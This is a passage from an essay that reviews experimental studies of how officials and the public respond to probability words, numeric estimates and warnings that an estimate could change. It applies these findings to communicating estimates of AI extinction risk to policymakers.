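The sentence about uncertainty did worst in these experiments, but it was vague. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study in which college students read news articles about cancer research and rated the lead scientist as more trustworthy when the scientist acknowledged specific limitations. A forecaster who gives no number might similarly do better by saying what evidence is missing than by saying only that the risk is uncertain.

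### Numbers and decisions

Critics of numerical estimates often say that a precise figure gives decision-makers false confidence. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this on national security officials, mostly military officers, studying at two American military colleges, and also surveyed members of the public online.

Participants read about proposals such as a raid to rescue hostages or a drone strike. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see probabilities in words and others to see percentages, so "likely" in one version was "65 percent" in the other. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

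| Participants | Change in support for acting when they saw numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three scenarios | −0.10 (p = .49) |
| 199 officials, one hostage scenario | −0.81 (p < .001) |
| 1,458 people online, three scenarios | −0.45 (p < .001) |

None of the groups became more eager to act, which is good evidence against the critics' worry. The second group of officials' willingness to wait also rose from 3.14 to 4.11. However, the largest group of officials to read all three scenarios showed no clear overall change in support.

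It is less clear that numbers made participants more careful, because the two versions may not have described the same risks. In the hostage scenario, the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians in one version and had a 35% chance of hurting them in the other. Earlier research found that people take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, so the raid probably looked more dangerous to participants who saw numbers. Friedman and colleagues don't claim to know why support fell, but suggest that people might dislike basing decisions on numbers.

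The cautious choice is harder to identify in AI policy than in a decision about launching a raid, where holding off is clearly more cautious. A minister considering a pause in AI development might see either the pause or continued development as the risky action, so it is unclear which one numerical estimates would discourage.

In the second experiment, people gave their own estimates on world affairs questions, either in percentages or by choosing from seven phrases. Those who used percentages made more extreme estimates than those who chose phrases, and their Brier scores were 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among the public. Among people who scored better than the median, the difference wasn't statistically significant. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about asking untrained people for their p(doom), but gives less reason to distrust people with good forecasting records.

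In a study with 1,894 participants, Friedman (2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*) found that two minutes of training significantly improved how national security officials judged uncertainty. Such brief training may make people less overconfident about ordinary questions, but nobody can use later outcomes to check whether it improves estimates of extinction risk.

### Telling readers that an estimate could change

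Someone giving a minister an estimate of 10% would want to warn that it might change. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, tested whether officials respond to such warnings. They gave 223 national security professionals three scenarios: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and restrictions on air travel after reports of a terrorist plot.

Each scenario included a probability. It also described how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how far they disagreed, and whether their estimate could change substantially if they kept investigating. The researchers varied each of these at random.

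Officials who were told that an estimate could change responded much as decision theory recommends. The supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) reports that this made them 0.59 points more willing to wait, on a seven-point scale. Lowering the probability of success, or of a real threat, by 15 percentage points had about the same effect, 0.53 points. Someone reporting a risk estimate could therefore reasonably expect a minister to notice the words "this could change a lot if we find out how hard alignment is".

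The effect depended on whether the analysts agreed with each other. These are the officials' average ratings for waiting:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Learning that the estimate could change raised the rating by 0.88 when analysts agreed, but by only 0.31 when they disagreed, which wasn't statistically significant. Officials seem to have wanted to wait whenever experts disagreed, even if waiting wouldn't help. Experts on AI risk disagree enormously, so ministers might respond to A and B in nearly the same way, by postponing the decision, even though they would gain nothing from the delay with B.

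The probabilities in the scenarios ranged from 10% to 95%, and the lowest are similar to some estimates of AI risk. But the officials were choosing whether to investigate a compound or a suspect for a little longer. Learning how hard alignment is could take years and might never happen, and the scenarios don't show how long officials would be willing to wait.

In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made forecasts and rated their confidence in three ways: how much reliable information they had, whether reasonable people could disagree, and whether their own answer might change with further study. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences between the ratings varied systematically from question to question. People without special training can apparently distinguish the three kinds of confidence.

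In June 2016, respondents gave an average chance of 38% that a terrorist attack would kill more than 100 people in the United States by the end of the year, even though the question had told them that no attack had killed that many since 9/11. One such attack in about fifteen years suggests a probability nearer 3% for half a year. Someone who thinks a rare disaster is 38% likely might find a 10% risk from AI reassuring, so forecasters may need to compare their figures with familiar risks.

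### Conditions and mixtures

None of these experiments gave readers a set of conditional estimates or a mixture. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's study learned that an estimate could change, but not that one answer would lower it to 1% and another would raise it to 64%. Readers might understand those details correctly, or they might take "64% if alignment is hard" to mean that the risk is 64%.

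Journalists are one audience whose understanding anyone can check. One newspaper's summary shortened Hubinger's deadline, but another article kept Williams's condition about regulation. Two articles are too few to show how often journalists keep such qualifications.

A 2024 study by Strueder and colleagues in *Medical Decision Making* looks at conditional wording in the questions researchers use to ask people for risk estimates. It is relevant to forecasters who have to supply conditional estimates, but it doesn't test whether readers of a report would notice the condition or apply it correctly.

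AI Impacts, which works on AI forecasting, concluded in its *Paper Summary* of the work by van der Bles and colleagues that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That conclusion is fair for unemployment and migration figures, but applying it to a forecast of human extinction is an extrapolation. The evidence is stronger for putting a number beside any probability word, since readers misunderstood the words in many countries and on several subjects. Whether ministers would use a mixture correctly or be confused by it is still a guess.
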